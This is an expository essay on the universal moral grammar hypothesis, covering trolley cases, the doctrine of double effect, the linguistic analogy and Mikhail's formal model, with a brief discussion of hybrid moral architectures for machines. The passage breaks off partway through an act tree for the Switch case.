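# Universal moral grammar as a model for rule-based moral intuition in machines

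## Trolley cases, fast moral judgment and the idea of a hybrid machine

Universal moral grammar is the hypothesis that humans share innate principles from which each person develops an unconscious system of moral rules. On this view, when someone hears about an act and immediately finds it wrong, their mind has already analysed who did what to whom, with what aim and by what means, and applied rules to that analysis without their noticing. The legal scholar John Mikhail, the psychologist Marc Hauser and the philosopher Susan Dwyer built the hypothesis on an analogy with the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of language. According to one of its two main rivals, quick verdicts are largely emotional reactions, which slower reasoning can correct. According to the other, people do follow moral rules but learn them from experience.

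The dispute matters for machines because one obvious way to build a moral machine is to copy a picture of the human mind that separates quick intuition from stated principle. Whether that picture is right depends on what quick intuition consists of, and much of the evidence on that comes from a small set of invented cases about runaway trains.

### Four cases

Trolley cases go back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the British philosopher Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram choosing between a track with five men on it and a track with one. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and added versions with a footbridge and with a track that loops back on itself. The versions below are the ones Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented to about 5,000 website visitors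 in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. Their short names roughly follow those in May's (2014) *Moral Judgment and Deontology*.

In Switch, Denise is a passenger on a train whose driver has just shouted that the brakes have failed, then fainted. Five people are on the track ahead, and the banks are too steep for them to escape. Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or do nothing and let the five die.

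In Footbridge, Frank is on a bridge over a railway track. An out-of-control train is approaching five people who cannot get off the track. Frank knows enough about trains to see that only a very heavy weight will stop the train, and the only such weight available is a large man with a backpack who is also on the bridge. Frank can push the man onto the track, killing him, or do nothing and let the five die.

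In Loop, Ned is out walking and is next to a switch that can send the train onto a side track for a short stretch. A man is standing on the side track with his back turned, and he is heavy enough to slow the train so that the five can escape.

Man-in-Front repeats Ned's story almost word for word, with an agent called Oscar, but the heavy object is now separate from the man, who is standing in front of it. The object slows the train, and the man dies because he is in the way.

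In all four cases one person dies if the agent acts and five die otherwise. Yet about nine in ten people accept what Denise does and about one in ten accept what Frank does, so something other than the number of deaths must affect their judgments. To test one candidate, Thomson asks whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted.

| Case | Could the agent save the five without the one? | Does the agent touch the one? |
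|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | No |
| Footbridge | No | Yes |
| Loop | No | No |
| Man-in-Front | Yes | No |

Switch and Footbridge differ in both columns, and Hauser and colleagues list another difference: Denise redirects an existing threat, while Frank creates a new one by pushing a man off a bridge. On Thomson's account, though, Frank also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five. It is not always obvious how to divide an act into parts, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to do it. With so many differences, comparing Switch and Footbridge cannot show which one matters. Hauser and colleagues wrote Loop and Man-in-Front to isolate the first column. They nearly succeeded, but only Ned's story describes the victim himself as a "heavy object", and critics have since raised this difference.

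### Means, side effects and double effect

The first column of the table shows whether a harm is a means or a side effect. A harm is a means if the plan works through it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan does not need it. The principle of double effect uses this distinction to hold that a harm one may not intend may still be permissible as a proportionate, unavoidable side effect of a good act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if their intention is to save their own life and they use no more force than the defence needs. Later Catholic writers set four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself; the agent must intend only the good effect; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and there must be a serious enough reason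 to allow the bad effect.

Foot's account of intention makes the principle easier to apply. People intend their ends and the means to those ends, even means they regret, but not the side effects they merely foresee. Foot's tram driver does not need the man on the other track to die, and it would be better if the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and lived. A judge who frames an innocent person to calm a murderous mob does need the victim to die, so if the hanging failed, he would have to find another way to kill him. The principle would permit the act in Switch and Man-in-Front and forbid it in Footbridge and Loop.

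Two other distinctions are close to this one. The first is between acts and omissions. May describes a pair of stories in which James saves five people by poisoning someone and Robert saves five by not giving someone an antidote. People judge James more harshly. This distinction cannot explain the trolley results, because the harmful option in all four cases is an act. It also differs from the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, because an omission can aim at a death, as when Foot imagines withholding food from a beggar because a hospital needs bodies for research. The second distinction is between side effects and accidents. In another experiment that May reports, Grace stirs poison into a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar. She neither intends nor foresees the death, whereas Denise foresees the death she causes.

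The principle does not permit every harm that is merely foreseen. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They did not need anyone to die, but they were still murderers, because earning a living is not an adequate reason for killing customers. There is also an old difficulty in separating the means from its foreseen side effects. In one example, cave explorers with a stick of dynamite find their way out blocked by a fat man stuck in the entrance. Foot finds it ridiculous to claim that they could intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death, but she admits that it is hard to state the rule that excludes this claim.

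In the end neither philosopher relied on the principle. Foot came to think that the cases are better explained by the duty not to injure people being stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone either way, so he should injure as few as possible. Thomson replied that a bystander who leaves the switch alone injures nobody, yet may still turn the trolley. She also thought it incredible that the few extra yards of track in her loop case could make a major moral difference. She appealed instead to rights, arguing that toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights whether or not a train is coming, while turning a trolley onto another track does not.

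None of this settles the psychological question, because double effect could be bad ethics and still be a good description of how people judge. The psychologists mainly took from the philosophers the method of changing one detail at a time, along with Thomson's warning against treating an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure".

### Verdicts without reasons

A fast moral judgment, or moral intuition, is a verdict reached without deliberation. *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* (Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues, 2019) defines such intuitions as spontaneous reactions to the moral quality of an act or omission, and distinguishes them from the arguments people offer afterwards. "Fast" describes how people reach the verdict more than how long they take, since visitors to the website could take as long as they liked.

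People are often poor at explaining these verdicts. Hauser and colleagues asked 597 people who had accepted Switch and rejected Footbridge to justify the difference. Any true difference between the two stories counted as an adequate answer. They discarded 267 answers that were blank or included invented facts, such as that the men on the track were reckless. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% could not name a difference. Some cited a gut feeling, and some defended one verdict by the number of lives saved and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without noticing the conflict. Discarding nearly half the answers makes the exact figure uncertain, though people who could state a principle would have had little need to invent facts. People who had read moral philosophy did better, but most of them also failed. For Loop and Man-in-Front, only three of 23 usable answers were adequate.

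Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, found that when people explained their verdicts, they generally cited the difference between act and omission and the difference between touching and not touching the victim. They did not cite the difference between means and side effect. So through introspection people can identify some of the rules that seem to shape their quick verdicts, but apparently not all of them.

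### Grammar as the model

Linguists have long studied confident judgments that people can't explain. Chomsky's generative grammar starts from the fact that speakers can tell whether a sentence they have never met before is well formed, using rules they cannot state. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, point out that every English speaker hears something wrong with "Him loves her" but few can say what. The short form of "is" provides a subtler example. "Frank's foolish" is fine, but nobody says "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" to mean "than Joe is". The rule is roughly that the short form needs another word after it, and children follow it without being taught it by their parents.

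Linguists try to write down the hidden rules, using speakers' judgments as data. Linguists in this tradition distinguish the grammar of a particular language, which each speaker acquires, from universal grammar, the innate principles that make it possible to acquire any language.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral principles might be hidden from the people who use them, as the rules of grammar are. The linguistic analogy is the claim that moral judgment should be studied the way linguists study grammar. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) distinguished the operative principles that produce a person's verdicts from the express principles the person states when asked to explain them. Earlier psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg had studied moral development largely through express principles. If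 the analogy holds, this is a poor way to find the operative principles, just as asking children why they cannot say "Where Frank's?" is a poor way to find the rules of English.

Mikhail and colleagues also proposed that a verdict depends on how the hearer mentally represents the act, not on the story's wording. This representation, called the structural description, breaks the act down into its parts, causes, intentions and effects. It would explain how people can give different answers to stories as alike as Ned's and Oscar's.

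The analogy combines the claim that people have a moral grammar, meaning an unconscious rule system, with the claim that part of it is innate. The first could be true without the second, so universal moral grammar needs separate evidence for innateness.

### The hybrid machine

A hybrid moral architecture is an AI design that combines learned moral judgment with explicitly stated principles. The simplest version has two parts. Engineers train the first part, a model, on many human verdicts about described situations until it can judge new ones. It gives no reasons for its verdicts. The second part is a list of written principles, which the program applies to the same situation. The model's verdict stands unless it conflicts with the principles, in which case the principles override it or the program refers the case to a person.

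A hybrid of learned judgment and written rules is attractive because each has strengths the other lacks. A model trained on moral verdicts can handle cases that no rule-writer thought of, but it also absorbs any prejudices in those verdicts, and what it has learned is hard to inspect. Written rules can be inspected and debated, but they leave many cases uncovered.

The arrangement borrows from dual-process theory, whose best-known defender is the psychologist Joshua Greene. On this theory, moral judgment comes from a fast automatic system and a slow controlled one. As Hauser and colleagues summarise Greene's position, emotion dominates when a harm is up close and personal, and favours verdicts that respect prohibitions, while reasoning dominates in more impersonal cases and favours the best overall outcome. When the two systems disagree, some further mechanism has to decide between them,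 and the designers of a hybrid machine have to specify it themselves.

A judge that has learned from popular verdicts will reject Frank's shove in the footbridge case. If the only written rule is "save as many lives as possible", it will permit the shove, and the override can change the result. If the designers instead write down the principle of double effect, the written rule will also forbid the shove and, if universal moral grammar is correct, will do so on the same ground as the people whose verdicts trained the judge. The written layer would then duplicate part of the learned one, possibly inaccurately, since few people can put the means principle into words.

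Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), who defend dual-process theory, acknowledge an objection from moral-grammar theorists in *Our multi-system moral psychology*. The objection is that a verdict requires computation over agents and their intentions, whatever part feeling plays. Even a gut reaction to the Frank case must somehow depend on recognizing that the man's body stops the train. If quick verdicts already follow rules, it is unclear what a hybrid machine would be combining.

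## The case for a moral grammar

Rawls compares morality to grammar in one short passage in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*. He pointed out that describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed takes theory far beyond school grammar, and he saw no reason to think that "familiar common sense precepts" would be enough to describe the sense of justice either.

Rawls did little with the linguistic analogy. As Hauser and colleagues note in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, it had vanished by the time he wrote *Justice as Fairness*, one of his last books. Others turned it into a research programme. Mikhail and colleagues set out its questions in a one-page paper in 1998, and Dwyer published *Moral Competence* a year later. Hauser brought the idea to general readers in *Moral Minds* (2006), where he argued that humans evolved "a moral instinct" that generates rapid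 judgments from "an unconscious grammar of action". In *Mind Your Morals* (2008), her review of the book, Dwyer credits him with using the analogy more fully than anyone before. Mikhail gave the analogy its most formal treatment in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

### Three questions

Mikhail and colleagues took three questions that Chomsky had asked about language and asked them about morality:

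1. What constitutes moral knowledge?
2. How do people acquire it?
3. How do they put it to use?

Their account of moral knowledge covers only the ability to tell permissible acts from impermissible ones. They propose that this ability is a system of rules that builds mental representations of acts and relates them to each other. Moral competence also includes attributing praise and blame, and perhaps resisting temptation. Dwyer starts with permissibility because researchers can easily collect judgments about it.

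We have to know what children acquire before we can explain how they acquire it. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, explains how Mikhail turns this into two standards. A theory is descriptively adequate if its principles yield the verdicts people give and assign a structural description to each. It is explanatorily adequate if it also describes the state a child starts in and how the child gets from there to the adult's rules. Hauser and colleagues admit that the field is far from meeting either standard. Moral psychologists have nothing comparable to linguists' catalogues of word order and agreement across the world's languages.

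### Competence and performance

Competence is the knowledge of rules in a person's mind, and performance is how the person uses it on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is exhausted or facing a stadium full of people may garble a sentence without having lost any knowledge of grammar. Mahlmann, in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, gives the example of loud techno music, which affects how well people solve mathematical problems, though nobody would study techno to learn how the mind does mathematics.

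People may misjudge an act because they are angry or stand to gain from it. Rawls therefore proposed to rely on "considered judgments", which people make calmly, with confidence and with nothing at stake. Trolley cases are useful partly because hardly anyone has a political or personal interest in them. Mahlmann complains that much recent work in moral psychology, such as experiments on whether smells affect verdicts, is about performance rather than moral competence.

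A theorist can dismiss any inconvenient verdict as a performance error. Demont points out that the psychologists who decide which verdicts count as evidence also build the theory. If they choose the verdicts with the theory in mind, its predictions will be trivially true.

In a commentary accompanying Hauser and colleagues' essay, the philosopher Ron Mallon describes a case where the choice matters. Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen found in 1993 that people facing trolley cases prefer to save relatives and friends. Rawls would probably have treated this preference as a distortion. But if evolution has given people a mechanism that makes a death seem worse the more closely the victim is related to them, a psychologist who discards those verdicts loses evidence about how the mechanism works. Hauser and colleagues reply that they do not yet know whether such biases belong to competence or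 to performance.

Linguists can sometimes tell whether a judgment about a sentence reflects a speaker's grammar or the limits of memory. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like nonsense, but with pencil and paper most speakers can work out that it is well formed, so it is reasonable to blame memory. There is no equally good test for morality. If someone changes their mind about Footbridge after an hour's thought, the extra thought may have removed a distortion, or it may have replaced the intuition with a conclusion reached another way.

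Moral grammar also distinguishes operative principles, which guide people's judgments, from express principles, which people state. Hauser and colleagues illustrate this with a baseball player who runs to where a fly ball will land. The player's brain must be computing something about the ball's path, but the player cannot say what, and knowing that the path is a parabola is no help on the field. Mikhail and colleagues do not assume that people are aware of their operative moral principles, can become aware of them, or can describe them accurately, but they also do not claim that people are unaware of all of them.

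Most of the people who accepted Switch and rejected Footbridge could not give the principle behind their verdicts, although, as far as anyone knows, nothing had distorted those verdicts. By contrast, a referee who misapplies a rule because he favours the home team, but can still recite it, has a performance problem.

### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail's book rests on two arguments, which Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, describes as inferences to the best explanation. An argument of this kind is only as good as its explanation is better than the alternatives. The argument for moral grammar goes roughly as follows:

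1. Adults can judge an unlimited number of acts, including acts they have never come across before.
2. Their experience is finite, so they cannot be looking up a stored verdict for each act.
3. Two acts with the same participants and the same outcome can receive different verdicts. A verdict must therefore depend on a structured representation of who did what to whom, and why.
4. A finite set of rules that apply to such representations would explain these facts better than anything else does.
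5. So adults probably have a moral grammar.

An example from Hauser and colleagues supports the third step. Most people will condemn a mother who gratuitously hits her three-year-old son, but not a three-year-old who gratuitously hits his mother, although only the roles have changed.

Both sides accept the first three steps. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a leading critic of the analogy, agrees that nobody can judge an event without first categorizing it, and says that only a "straw version" of the rival theories would leave this out. The two sides disagree about the fourth step. Hauser and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong view. On the weak view, an unconscious analysis of the act comes first, and emotion or reasoning may then produce the verdict. On the strong view, the rules produce the verdict on their own, and any emotion follows from it.

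The argument supports the weak view much better than the strong one, because feelings attached to kinds of act could also cover unlimited new cases. Prinz, for example, thinks that judging stealing wrong consists in having a negative sentiment towards it, which makes a person angry at thieves and guilty about their own thefts. He also suggests that people store typical examples, such as a typical murder, and condemn an act less the more it differs from the example.

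Hauser and colleagues respond that Prinz's sentiment is "apparently identical" to their moral faculty, because it takes in descriptions of acts and produces verdicts. This is too quick, because Prinz needs structural descriptions but not exact rules. He needs the descriptions because a killing can resemble a typical murder in the killer's intention as well as in the amount of blood. If he is right, verdicts should change gradually as cases become less typical, while a rule against using people as a means should produce a fairly sharp break.

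### The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus

The "stimulus" in this argument is the evidence that children get about right and wrong while growing up, and the claim is that it is too thin to account for what they end up knowing:

1. Adults have some operative principles that they cannot state.
2. People cannot explicitly teach a principle that they cannot state.
3. The other evidence available to children, such as scolding, praise and example, is compatible with many different sets of principles.
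4. Yet children acquire much the same principles, quickly and without much effort.
5. The best explanation is that children start out with innate principles that exclude most of the alternatives.

In their 1998 paper, Mikhail and colleagues go almost directly from the second step to the last. That is not enough, because children can learn things nobody explicitly teaches them, as they do when they pick up a regional accent by listening. The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth steps.

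Dwyer supports the case for a moral grammar by pointing out that children all over the world become moral judges, whether or not they receive much moral instruction or grow up in a religious culture. But she also says that a child's surroundings influence the content of these judgments and do not determine whether the child can make them at all. An innate capacity to judge is much less than a set of innate principles. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but denies that morality is innate.

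Prinz also disputes the third step in his commentary. He argues that children usually learn grammar without being corrected, whereas adults constantly correct children's behaviour, by punishing them and by showing anger at what other people do. He concedes that no parent teaches a child that shoving someone off a footbridge is worse than diverting a train towards them, but children might extrapolate this from what their parents do teach. Hauser and colleagues list whether a child's environment provides enough information as an open question, which only studies of children and of different cultures can answer.

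The argument for moral grammar could succeed even if the argument for its innateness fails. Chess players can tell legal moves from illegal ones in positions that have never occurred before by applying a finite set of rules to a structured representation of the board. They learned all of those rules, and adults could have a moral grammar in the same sense. But the argument for innateness depends on the argument for moral grammar, since, as Martin notes, there is no point in explaining how children acquire a moral grammar if adults don't have one.

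Of the two arguments, the one for moral grammar matters more to someone designing a machine. If it is right, the machine needs information about intentions and causes to reproduce human verdicts, wherever humans got their rules. The poverty argument bears on the narrower question of whether the kind of examples a child meets would be enough to train the machine.

### Parameters and legal concepts

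Hauser and Mikhail propose different versions of the moral grammar. Hauser borrows the idea of parameters from Chomsky's linguistics. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after. On Chomsky's account, a child already expects one of these two orders and only has to learn which one their language uses. In *The Seeds of Humanity*, Hauser (2008) applies this idea to morality, where he thinks cultures select among options that biology provides.

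Hauser and colleagues use killing as an example. All cultures generally forbid it, but the exceptions vary. In some societies, they write, custom has expected a wife's relatives to kill her for adultery, while in the historical American South it was up to her husband. They also suggest that a parameter can have a default setting. People may start out treating sex with close relatives, from first cousins to siblings, as forbidden, and their culture can modify this to some extent.

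In Mikhail's version, the structural description of an act includes legal wrongs such as battery and homicide, which count as wrong unless something justifies them. He defines battery as touching a person without their "express, implied or hypothetical consent". Legal definitions make the theory precise because each one lists elements that a researcher can check against an act to work out what the theory predicts.

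Hauser's version has the opposite weakness, because nobody has produced a list of moral parameters. Prinz doubts that anyone could. Depending on the culture, he says, the people one may harm include criminals, outsiders, children, women, the elderly and teenagers going through a rite of passage, and the permitted harm ranges from brief pain to death. That variation does not look like the product of a small set of parameters. Theorists could treat every contested policy as its own parameter, but then parameters would explain nothing. This seems to be a strong objection to Hauser's parameters, but it does little damage to the rest of the analogy, and Hauser and colleagues themselves say they could do without parameters.

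Demont asks where the concept of battery in Mikhail's account comes from. If it is innate, he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a child tacitly grasps something that lawyers define in terms of hypothetical consent. Researchers may be able to test this by checking whether children judge a doctor's injection differently from a stranger's jab, or whether they object when someone drags an unconscious person out of a fire. If people instead absorb the concept from their surroundings, Mikhail's account could still describe the moral grammar of adults in societies with that concept, but it would lose much of its claim to be universal.

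### How far morality resembles language

The linguist Jackendoff (2009), in *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws*, is sympathetic to the idea of a moral grammar but finds Rawls's parallel between morality and language "a bit shallow". People have language in order to communicate, and their ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical is a side effect. Judging is the point of moral competence, because it helps to determine how people treat the person they have judged. This helps researchers, because the judgments they collect are what they want to explain. But it also gives people reasons to adjust their judgments, which they seldom have when a linguist asks them about contractions.

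Prinz observes that nobody starts a war over whether nouns go before adjectives, while people in a moral conflict assume that their own values are the only acceptable ones. He adds that adults acquire new values through religious conversion or feminist consciousness-raising, apparently more easily than they learn a second language. Hauser and colleagues reply that no one has systematically compared how people acquire a first and a second morality.

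Linguists who discover a rule of grammar go on speaking as before, but Hauser and colleagues themselves suspect that people who learn about a moral principle such as double effect may change how they judge and behave. If so, the moral faculty is more open to conscious reasoning than the language faculty is, which counts against the strong version of the analogy, on which the two work in much the same way. Quick verdicts could still follow rules, since a person can overrule a verdict and still feel inclined toward it.

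Dwyer thinks that arguing about morality misleads people about its foundations. Because public debate is full of moral principles, such as the principle that killing is worse than letting die, it seems natural that people should be able to state their own. Such principles are useful for making policy, but she would find it "curious indeed" if they were innate. She and Hauser also think double effect is too coarse to be innate.

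In their 2007 critical appraisal *Universal Moral Grammar*, the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob concluded that grammatical concepts are of limited value for understanding moral judgment. A summary of Dupoux's seminar in *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), the yearbook of the Paris research school EHESS, gives one reason. Moral intuitions have an automatic, inaccessible and biologically determined component, but they also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on the person's place in society. The rules are difficult to study separately if beliefs affect their output at every point.

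Dwyer and Hauser wrote a joint reply, accusing the two critics in its title of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. Dwyer explains what she wants to keep more clearly in her review. She claims that morality and language both depend on a normative faculty, not that morality is "like" language. A normative faculty is a structure in the mind that limits what a person can come to accept in some domain. One such structure restricts the grammars a child can acquire, and another would restrict the moralities. Hauser and colleagues also allow for a weak version of the analogy that serves only as a guide to asking good questions. That version is hard to object to, but it doesn't support the claim that anything about morality is innate.

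Another dispute was partly a misunderstanding. Prinz argued that the combinations of agent, intention and harm in the supposed moral grammar belong to the general ability to understand actions, since psychopaths, for instance, can recognize that one person is intentionally hurting another. Hauser and colleagues replied that they had never thought otherwise. On their account, general abilities produce the description of the act, and only the principles that turn it into a verdict are specific to morality. This leaves a smaller moral faculty than the phrase "moral grammar" suggests. A moral parser, the part of a mind or machine that produces the structural description, would rely mostly on ordinary understanding of what people do and why.

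Perhaps the most serious objection is that a rule can describe behaviour without being represented in anyone's mind, just as a formula can describe a planet's orbit. Mallon distinguishes an external project, which looks for principles that match people's verdicts, from an internal one, which looks for the mechanisms that produce them. He thinks Rawls was pursuing the external project. Rawls says that an account of moral capacities may need "fairly sophisticated mathematics" and the idea of an original position, an imaginary situation in which people agree on principles of justice. He probably didn't think people go through all this when they judge something unfair.

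In an example Mallon borrows from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, one mental system might check whether the good outcome outweighs the bad one, while an unrelated system reacts to intended harm. People's verdicts would then fit the principle of double effect even though no part of the mind contained it. Mahlmann mentions critics who go further, holding that unconscious rule-following is impossible by definition, but if they were right, linguists would have to give up unconscious grammar too.

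Hauser and colleagues accept Mallon's distinction between principles that fit people's moral verdicts and principles in people's minds that produce them. They say they are looking for the second kind, and that finding the first is a step towards it. Mallon replies that more verdicts of the same kind will not get them there, however many cultures agree, because one mechanism and a hundred mechanisms could produce the same answers. Evidence of a different kind could help, such as brain damage that removes one part of the pattern of verdicts and leaves the rest, or cases in which a single rule and a pair of competing systems predict different verdicts. Looking for such cases requires a version of the grammar exact enough to make predictions.

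## How the grammar computes a verdict

Mikhail's model of the moral grammar is exact enough to work through by hand. A short version appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2007. The long version, "Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence", first appeared in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (2009), a collection edited by Ross, Bartels and colleagues, and is chapter 6 of Mikhail's 2011 book. He later revised one of the model's central concepts, battery.

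The model takes a short story about an act and returns one of three verdicts: forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Martin explains that it does this with two sets of rules. Conversion rules turn the story into a structural description, and deontic rules then use that description to assign a verdict.

The steps below have an order, but Mikhail's model does not require the brain to follow it. Mikhail relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, which procedure it uses, and how its hardware carries out that procedure. The model covers only the first, so it could be correct even if people do all the steps at once.

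### From the story to a structural description

The stories contain much less information than the model needs. The Switch story does not mention a collision between the train and the man on the side track, or call anything a means or a battery. Mikhail (2011), in *Elements of moral cognition*, calls this gap the poverty of the perceptual stimulus. It concerns the information a hearer gets from one story, whereas the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus concerns the information a child gets over a whole childhood.

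The conversion rules fill the gap in five stages. Applied to Denise, who can turn a runaway train away from five people and onto one, they go roughly like this:

1. Temporal structure. The hearer picks out the events and puts them in order. Denise throws the switch, the train turns, the train hits the man, and the man dies.
2. Causal structure. The hearer unpacks the verbs that contain a hidden cause. To kill someone is to cause them to die, and to save the five is to cause the train not to kill them. The result is a causal chain, which forks wherever one event has two separate effects.
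3. Moral structure. The hearer marks effects as good or bad. A person's death is a bad effect. Anything that prevents a bad effect is a good one, so the survival of the five is good.
4. Intentional structure. The hearer works out what Denise is aiming at. Without evidence to the contrary, the rule is to assume that an agent aims at the good effects and would rather avoid the bad ones. Saving the five is therefore her end. Whatever lies on the causal chain between her movement and that end is a means, and any other effect she foresees is a side effect.
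5. Deontic structure. The hearer notes which of Denise's acts are batteries or homicides, and whether each is an end, a means or a side effect.

Surprisingly, people rely on the third stage's judgments of good and bad to work out what an agent intends in the fourth. Trolley stories rarely state anyone's intentions, and the sequence of events does not reveal them, since it would be the same if Denise wanted the man dead. If the story added that she had hated him for years and had been waiting for a chance like this, the assumption of good intentions would no longer hold. His death would be her end, and the model would classify her throwing the same switch as forbidden.

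### How one act generates another

The structural description needs a way to represent several acts that an agent performs with one movement. Mikhail takes this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Goldman observed that people do some things by doing others. He treated these as separate acts and called the relation between them level-generation. For example, moving a finger generates flipping a switch, which generates turning on a light.

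The word "by" can be used to test whether one act generates another. If the agent does B by doing A, then A generates B. The relation runs only one way, so a person turns on a light by flipping a switch, but not the reverse. Each chain of acts starts with a basic act, such as bending a knee or extending an arm, which the agent does not do by doing anything else.

One act can generate another without causing it. A driver who extends an arm from the car window generates a turn signal, because a convention of the road gives the movement that meaning. In the model, Frank's push off the footbridge generates a battery in much the same way. The push itself counts as a battery under the rule that defines battery, rather than causing one later.

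An act tree records these relations. The trees below are indented lists in which each act generates the acts indented one step beneath it. Two acts at the same depth under one parent are on separate branches, and neither generates the other.

Mikhail's book also divides level-generation into two kinds. Roughly, one act K-generates another (K for knowledge) if the agent knows the first will bring about or amount to the second. One act I-generates another (I for intention) if the agent does the first for the sake of the second, as the final goal or as a step towards it. When Denise throws the switch, she K-generates the man's death and I-generates the rescue. Ordinary English has a test for this difference too. Denise turned the train in order to save the five, but most people would hesitate to say she turned it in order to kill the man.

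### The deontic rules

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, can define all three verdicts in terms of one of them:

- An act is permissible if it is not forbidden.
- An act is obligatory if failing to do it is forbidden.

So the model needs only rules that forbid things and rules that lift a prohibition. It also needs a default for everything else, and Mikhail uses a principle of natural liberty, on which any act is permissible unless some rule forbids it. Three prohibitions and one exception are enough for the trolley cases:

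- The prohibition of battery forbids purposely or knowingly making harmful or offensive contact with someone who does not consent.
- The prohibition of homicide forbids purposely or knowingly killing someone.
- The rescue principle forbids failing to prevent a death or other serious harm if the agent could prevent it without endangering themselves or breaking a more basic rule.
- The principle of double effect permits an otherwise forbidden act if (a) the forbidden act is neither the agent's end nor a means to it, (b) the agent aims at the good effects and not at the bad ones, (c) the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and (d) no morally better alternative is available.

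Unlike the Catholic version of double effect, Mikhail's rule starts with an act that another rule already forbids and states when the act is permitted anyway. Condition (d) is easy to overlook because the standard stories offer only two options. If Denise could also send the train down an empty third track, (d) would fail and she would no longer be permitted to turn it towards the man. If one person were ahead of the train and five were on the side track, (c) would fail instead.

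Two cases from the philosopher James Rachels show how the prohibitions apply to acts and omissions. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped, hit his head and fallen face down in the water, and he stands by until the boy is dead. Under the model, Smith commits battery and homicide, while Jones breaks only the rescue principle because he does not touch the boy. The model forbids what each man did on different grounds, which is compatible with thinking them equally wicked.

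### Battery

Most of the model's results depend on the definition of battery. In his early work, Mikhail took it from William Prosser, a leading American authority on torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue. Prosser defined battery, in brief, as any contact with a person that was neither permitted nor privileged. In *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), a draft of the article *Any Animal Whatever?* (2014), Mikhail rejects this definition as incomplete because it leaves out harm and does not make clear that only an act, not an omission, can be a battery.

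His new definition comes from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarises the common law. The first Restatement has five elements: an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact, a lack of consent and a lack of privilege. (A privilege is a special permission, such as the one to use force in self-defence.) The second Restatement, from 1965, keeps only the first three in the definition and treats consent and privilege as defences. Mikhail does the same:

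harmful battery = [ACT, INTENT (harmful or offensive), CONTACT (harmful)]

"Act" here means only a voluntary movement of the body, not its results. If someone shoots a person, the act is the movement of the hand, and everything after that, including the bullet's flight, is a consequence. The legal concept of an act is therefore nearly the same as Goldman's basic act.

"Intent" is broader than in ordinary speech, because lawyers count a result as intended if the agent either wants it or is substantially certain that it will happen. Mikhail illustrates how odd this is with a golfer who is sure he cannot drive the ball over a pond but tries as hard as he can. In the legal sense he intends to lose the ball in the water, even if he clears the pond with the best shot of his life. Mikhail therefore separates the two kinds of intent, which gives him two kinds of battery:

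purposeful battery = [voluntary movement, GOAL of harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact]

knowing battery = [voluntary movement, BELIEF that harmful or offensive contact will follow, harmful contact]

"Contact" is broader still. Agents can commit battery by striking the cane someone is holding or kicking the horse she is riding. They can also do it without touching anything near the victim, by throwing a rock or, as in the American case *Garratt v. Dailey*, by pulling away a chair as an elderly woman is about to sit down. By the same reasoning, turning a train towards a man is a battery if the agent knows that it will hit him. So Denise and Frank both commit battery, and the model has to explain why people judge them differently by the fact that Frank's battery is purposeful and Denise's is merely knowing.

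Consent is the most important defence, and it comes in three forms. Boxers give express consent to being hit. Someone who queues for a vaccination and holds out an arm gives implied consent, even if she privately does not want the injection. An unconscious accident victim gives no consent, but a reasonable person in her position would have agreed to treatment, and lawyers call this hypothetical consent.

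Mikhail tested hypothetical consent with a reversed version of Footbridge. Luke sees a man in the path of a train and can save him only by throwing him clear, which will injure him. Mikhail asked participants whether Luke may throw the man, using the same words as in the ordinary version, and the vast majority said yes. A rule about "throwing a man" could not have produced different answers to the two versions. The model can, because a reasonable person would accept a few injuries to save his own life.

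### Switch and Footbridge

Mikhail's slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), contain his act trees for these two cases. Each act has a time. The agent's main movement happens at t(0), an earlier one at t(−m), and the letters n, o and p stand for intervals of unspecified length. Here is the tree for Switch with Denise as the agent:

- Denise throws the switch, t(0): means
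  - Denise turns the train, t(+n): means
    - Denise prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n): end
    - Denise causes the train to hit the man, t(+n+o): side effect, battery
      - Denise kills the man, t(+n+o+p): side effect, homicide

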